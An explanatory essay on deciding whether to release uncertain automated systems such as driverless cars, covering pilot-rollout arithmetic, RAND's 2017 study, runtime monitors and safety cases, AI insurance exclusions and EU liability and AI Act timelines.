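Suppose human operators of some machine cause 1,000 deaths a year, and a new system could take over from them. The evidence gives the system a 70% chance of halving the deaths and a 30% chance of doubling them. Refusing it means 10,000 deaths over ten years. If the organisation releases it everywhere and can never go back, the expected number of deaths (the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances) is

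0.7 × 5,000 + 0.3 × 20,000 = 9,500.

This is only slightly better than refusing. If the chance of a good system were 65%, the figure would be 10,250, and refusing would be better. The two choices break even at a chance of two-thirds, and hardly anyone can estimate the chance precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that.

Now suppose the organisation first runs a one-year pilot on 1% of use, the pilot reveals which kind of system it has, and it then releases only a good one. During that year human operators cause 990 deaths, and the system causes 5 if it is good or 20 if it is bad. The expected total is

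0.7 × (990 + 5 + 9 × 500) + 0.3 × (990 + 20 + 9 × 1,000) ≈ 6,850.

The table compares this with other choices. For the limited release, we assume that engineers are 95% sure of the system in one part of its work, which accounts for a fifth of the deaths, and that the organisation never extends the release.

| Choice | Expected deaths over ten years | Extra deaths if the system is bad |
|---|---|---|
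| Refuse | 10,000 | 0 |
| Release everywhere, permanently | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Limit to a fifth of the work | 9,150 | 2,000 |
| Pilot on 1% for a year, then decide | 6,850 | 10 |
| Release everywhere, reverse after a year if bad | 6,800 | 1,000 |
| Pilot on 10% for three months, then decide | 6,590 | 25 |

An organisation that knew from the start whether the system was good would expect 6,500 deaths, so finding out can reduce expected deaths by up to 3,000 compared with permanent release. The one-year pilot achieves most of that reduction. It would lead to fewer expected deaths than refusing the system even if the system had only a one in 400 chance of being good, because a bad system would cause so few extra deaths in a pilot.

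A reversible full release has 50 fewer expected deaths than the one-year pilot, but it risks 1,000 extra deaths instead of 10. The 50-death advantage would also disappear if bringing back the human operators took two months longer than planned. After a year without work, many of them may have left or lost practice.

The larger, shorter pilot does better than both. An organisation learns more from a pilot when the system is used more, and 10% for three months gives two and a half times as much use as 1% for a year. But three months may not include a winter, and investigators need time to work out what caused each death.

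### When a pilot doesn't reveal the truth

All the large savings in the table depend on learning whether the system is good. The pilot in the example could realistically show this, because about 5 people would die with a good system and 20 with a bad one. If the organisation released the system only when 10 or fewer people died in the pilot, it would make the wrong decision by chance a little over 1% of the time.

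The same pilot would be nearly useless if deaths were rarer. If human operators caused 10 deaths a year instead of 1,000, a pilot on 1% of use would most likely pass without a death whether the system was good or bad. Seeing no deaths would raise the chance that it was good only from 70% to about 73%. This is the limit on testing discussed earlier, and it applies to systems such as airliners.

Smaller differences are hard to detect too. Suppose a good system cuts deaths by 10% and a bad one raises them by 10%. The one-year pilot would see about 9 deaths with the good system and 11 with the bad one, and the same rule would approve the bad system 46% of the time. A mistake would do less harm here, though, because the two systems are more alike.

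Pilots can also mislead for reasons other than chance. Organisations like to start in easy places, such as a city without snow or a hospital with keen staff. If half of all bad systems looked good in the pilot and failed later, the expected total would rise from 6,850 to 8,200. If all of them did, it would be 9,550, slightly worse than permanent release without a pilot, because the pilot would only have caused a delay.

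The example also leaves out software updates. It assumes the system stays either good or bad for ten years, but a real one may improve after release, and the best-known argument for releasing early depends on this possibility.

### RAND's case for not waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled American road deaths under three policies for releasing driverless cars. The policies allowed the cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

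In the short term, the permissive policy saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths. In one of the 500 scenarios in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars released in 2020, when they were 10% safer, saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, cars held back until 2040, when they were almost perfect, saved 580,000.

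Most of the 1.1 million comes from the cars' improvement after release. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, if cars that were 10% safer had replaced every driver at once and never improved, they would have saved about 185,000 lives over 50 years. In RAND's scenario, though, the cars were about 90% safer by 2035. Kalra and Groves expected driverless cars to improve faster the more they drove, so delaying their release would also delay their improvement. If a company can learn nearly as much from a small fleet and a good simulator, waiting would lose fewer lives than they estimated.

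The model also starts with cars that are 10% safer, whereas in the ten-year example nobody knows whether the system is safer. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra had earlier calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to detect even a 20% reduction in deaths. So the results are a good argument against demanding near-perfection from a car known to be better than people, but they don't show how to identify such a car. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online version of the model, describes the forces behind its projections as "deeply uncertain".

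Kalra's husband was running a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said his role had no influence on the report, which went through peer review.

One objection to early release is that the people who bear the risk may not be those who benefit. Suppose human drivers kill 800 people in cars and 200 on foot, and a new system kills 600 and 300. Total deaths fall by 10%, but pedestrians, who never chose to take part, are 50% more likely to die. The objection doesn't justify refusing every new system, since pedestrians don't consent to human drivers either, but it is a reason to count deaths separately for each group during a pilot and to stop if they rise in one group while falling in the other.

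Early deaths could also reduce public confidence. Kalra said a backlash against even a relatively safe car could stop the industry, "resulting in potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She thought the right policy was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting for near-perfect ones. Confidence is already low. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it and 61% would be afraid to.

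In the ten-year example, a backlash could easily outweigh the 50-life advantage of a full, reversible release over the one-year pilot. Suppose engineers could fix a bad system by the end of the third year, and the fixed version would save 3,500 lives over the remaining seven. If 1,000 extra deaths in the first year led to a lasting ban, those 3,500 lives would not be saved. With a 30% chance of a bad system, the expected loss is 1,050 lives. A pilot makes such a ban less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Cruise lost its permits after its car dragged one pedestrian.

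### What each deployment tool covers

Engineers have several ways to learn about a system, or to limit the damage it can do, before they depend on it fully.

In *shadow mode*, a system runs on live inputs while its outputs affect nothing. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model this way. If a year in shadow mode revealed whether the system was good or bad, expected deaths would be 6,850, the same as with the one-year pilot, and a bad system would cause no extra deaths. But shadow mode can't reveal everything a pilot can. If a car's software would have braked and the human driver didn't, nobody learns how the driver behind would have reacted. Nor does a hospital learn whether its doctors will ignore the alerts. Shadow mode is best for checking whether a model stays accurate on local data, and it makes sense to do this before a pilot.

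A narrow operational domain reduces the number of situations that a system has to handle. Borg and colleagues explain that the car industry's standard ISO 26262 grades a hazard by how likely people are to meet it, how well the driver could control it, and how badly it could hurt someone. Keeping a shuttle to one route helps make people less likely to meet a hazard, and limiting it to 30 kilometres per hour helps make injuries less severe, since it has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 60. Neither restriction improves control if there is no driver. The system must also be able to detect when it is leaving its domain and respond safely. For example, it might need to stop when fog comes down, or when roadworks have appeared overnight on an approved route.

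In a staged release, the size of each step matters. By the failure-rate formula for testing, a system that has worked 10,000 times without failure could still fail about three times in 10,000. If the next stage has 100,000 uses, the organisation should be prepared for as many as 30 failures, compared with about six if it has 20,000. The organisation should also decide in advance what result would stop the expansion, because managers who have already announced the next city will find it easy to explain away a bad month. Staged release gives little protection against failures that occur only at scale, such as thousands of cars calling for remote help at once.

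A runtime monitor works like the safety cage that Borg and colleagues recommended. For example, a radar could trigger the brakes whenever something solid is within stopping distance, regardless of what the camera's neural network detects. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss only one in a million. If the monitor misses half of the pedestrians the network misses, both miss one in 20,000, so the monitor only halves the risk. A monitor can't catch an error that looks like normal behaviour, and a sensitive one will cause needless stops, which are dangerous on a motorway.

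A safety case is useful because engineers have to write down why they think the system is acceptably safe, including assumptions such as "the pilot city is representative", so that an independent reviewer can challenge their reasoning. Writing one doesn't by itself make the system safer, and a team that has already decided to release may collect only the evidence that supports its case. The argument also goes out of date when engineers retrain the model or extend its operating domain, so somebody then has to check which parts still hold.

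Incident reporting deals with failures that other safeguards missed. It is most useful when it includes near misses, which are far more common than deaths and often have the same causes. Aviation has long encouraged pilots to report their own mistakes by promising confidentiality and some protection from penalties. But reports come too late for the first victim, and they give no failure rate unless somebody also records how much people use the system.

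### How insurers price doubt

Insurers must either price a risk they are unsure about or decline to cover it. An ordinary premium is roughly the expected loss plus the insurer's costs and a margin for uncertainty. AI makes this calculation difficult because there are few past claims to go by and many customers may use the same model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and would get more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing for all of them at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but one year in 100 the insurer loses $1 billion. It must either keep far more money in reserve and charge for doing so, or exclude the risk.

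In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each removes from a general liability policy. The widest (CG 40 47) removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another (CG 40 48) removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third (CG 35 08) applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

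The exclusions may not apply to a pedestrian detector. They define generative AI as a trained system that can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A detector creates no content in the usual sense, although an insurer might argue that its output is a response. Berkley, another American insurer, goes much further and excludes any use of AI in policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. Very wide wording could work against the insurer. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that it could also cover predictive text and long-used clinical software, and that courts interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

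The number of policies that contain the new exclusions is unclear. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he stood to gain if they did. In July 2026, a Verisk vice-president who had helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that AIG and Chubb have the option of using the exclusions. It also cites the broker Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes it.

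Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad exclusions and has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, told investors that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" and that the industry needed to understand how the risks add up. Marsh has an interest in wide cover because it acts for insurance buyers. Still, an exclusion is poor evidence that a system is dangerous. An insurer may believe that a model is better than the people it replaces and still be unwilling to cover a thousand copies of it because of the combined risk.

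Insurers can learn little about physical harm from AI lawsuits. A study by the broker Gallagher found almost eleven times as many AI-related suits in 2025 as in 2021, but the categories it named were patents, copyright, and privacy or other personal harms, each making up 10% to 12% of cases.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from Cowbell, on sale from 1 January 2027, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. Insurers often test a model before they cover it, which works as an outside audit, but Testudo planned to sell its policy without lengthy audits. A buyer who treats insurance as evidence of safety should therefore ask what the insurer tested and how much it stands to lose.

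Insurance cover can also depend on whether a person checks the output. In an example from National Law Review, software that writes up a consultation invents a critical detail, the doctor misses it, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. The doctor's malpractice policy should pay if it has no AI exclusion. It is less clear that the policy would apply if the false note had triggered a prescription with no doctor involved. A hospital that removes the human check to save time may therefore need new insurance.

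### Who pays when a system causes harm?

Liability law decides which organisation first bears the loss. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

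An injured person without access to a neural network could find it almost impossible to prove that the model is defective. The directive therefore lets courts presume a defect in technically or scientifically complex cases, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*. The claimant must still show that a defect is likely, and the maker can try to disprove it. This moves some of the burden of opacity from the victim to the company that chose an opaque model. The law firm Reed Smith adds that companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and that failing to provide security updates can count as a defect.

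The rules may not take effect in every member state at the same time. Each state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and in June about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Strict liability gives makers a reason to take doubt seriously, but it can also make them too cautious. In the ten-year example, a company that sold a good system might face claims over some of the 500 deaths that still happened each year. It would earn nothing for the 500 it prevented, unless customers paid more for a safer product. A taxi company that replaces its own drivers saves money when crashes fall, because it was already paying for the crashes its drivers caused.

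### Europe's postponed duties

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act was supposed to require evidence of safety before high-risk systems went on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed those duties, including the rules on human oversight in Articles 14 and 26.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
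| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. This is reasonable, because a company can't easily show that it meets a requirement before anyone has settled how to measure it. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

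The rules for older systems may do more harm than the delay. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This rewards an early launch and could discourage improvements. A company that redesigned a stroke detector in 2029 to fix a weakness would have to make the whole product meet the new duties, while a competitor that left its detector alone would not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

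Other law still applies in the meantime. A medical device, for instance, must satisfy the EU's medical device rules. For machinery, the regulation moves the AI requirements into the machinery rules, where they should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Turning an engineer's doubt into evidence

An engineer's doubt can improve a decision even before anyone tests it, if engineers doubt bad systems more often than good ones. In a version of the ten-year example, the organisation can only refuse the system or release it permanently, and its engineers object to 80% of bad systems and 40% of good ones. If they object to this one, the chance that it is bad rises from 30% to 46%, and the organisation should refuse it. If they don't object, the chance falls to 12.5%, and the organisation should release it. Following this rule gives 8,500 expected deaths, 1,000 fewer than releasing the system without asking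 the engineers.

The benefit disappears if engineers object to everything, because their objections then give no information about a particular system. An organisation can check for this by recording each objection and its outcome. Most organisations probably have too few releases to calculate such percentages, but even a short record would show whether any earlier objections had proved right.

Engineers' doubts are more useful to a manager when they name a possible failure, explain why they expect it, and say what test result would change the decision. "I don't trust the detector" gives the manager little to act on. An engineer could instead say, "The detector may miss people in wheelchairs at dusk, because the training set has only 40 such pictures. We should run 200 trials on a track and not start evening service if it misses any." If the detector passes all 200 trials, the engineers can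 be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1.5% of such people under those conditions. That rate may still be too high for evening service, but the manager and engineers can now discuss a number. The concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were also about particular faults and came from tests.

Organisations should also record the doubt and how they answered it. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on 21 interviews with people from American engineering firms, their clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing bodies. Participants generally wanted firms to record the engineering judgement, including which of the AI's assumptions the engineers had accepted or rejected and why, but not every use of AI. Licensing officials added that the engineer who signs a design must take an active part in the work, not just read the final document. The interviews can't show how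 common these views are. They concern AI tools that help design things like bridges, but the same kind of record would suit a decision to release a detector.

Putting doubts in writing creates a legal risk, which may discourage people from doing it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, said that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported inside a company to deny cover to its directors, according to Hindustan Times. Haven Safety AI's *New 2026 Insurance Exclusions and First-of-Its-Kind Federal Ruling Raise the Stakes* (2026), a press release from a company that sells safety software, says that AI makes internal safety records more visible in lawsuits, and that courts have long used such records to judge what an organisation knew and how it responded. An unanswered warning would look very bad in court, but it would probably help the company's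 defence if the company had followed it with a test and a reasoned decision. The warning might also prompt a test that nobody would otherwise have run.

Some doubts are specific but too expensive to test, such as whether a failure might happen once in a billion miles. The organisation can still write them down and use the system where they matter less. For example, the cars can stop running before sunset until somebody shows that the detector works at dusk.
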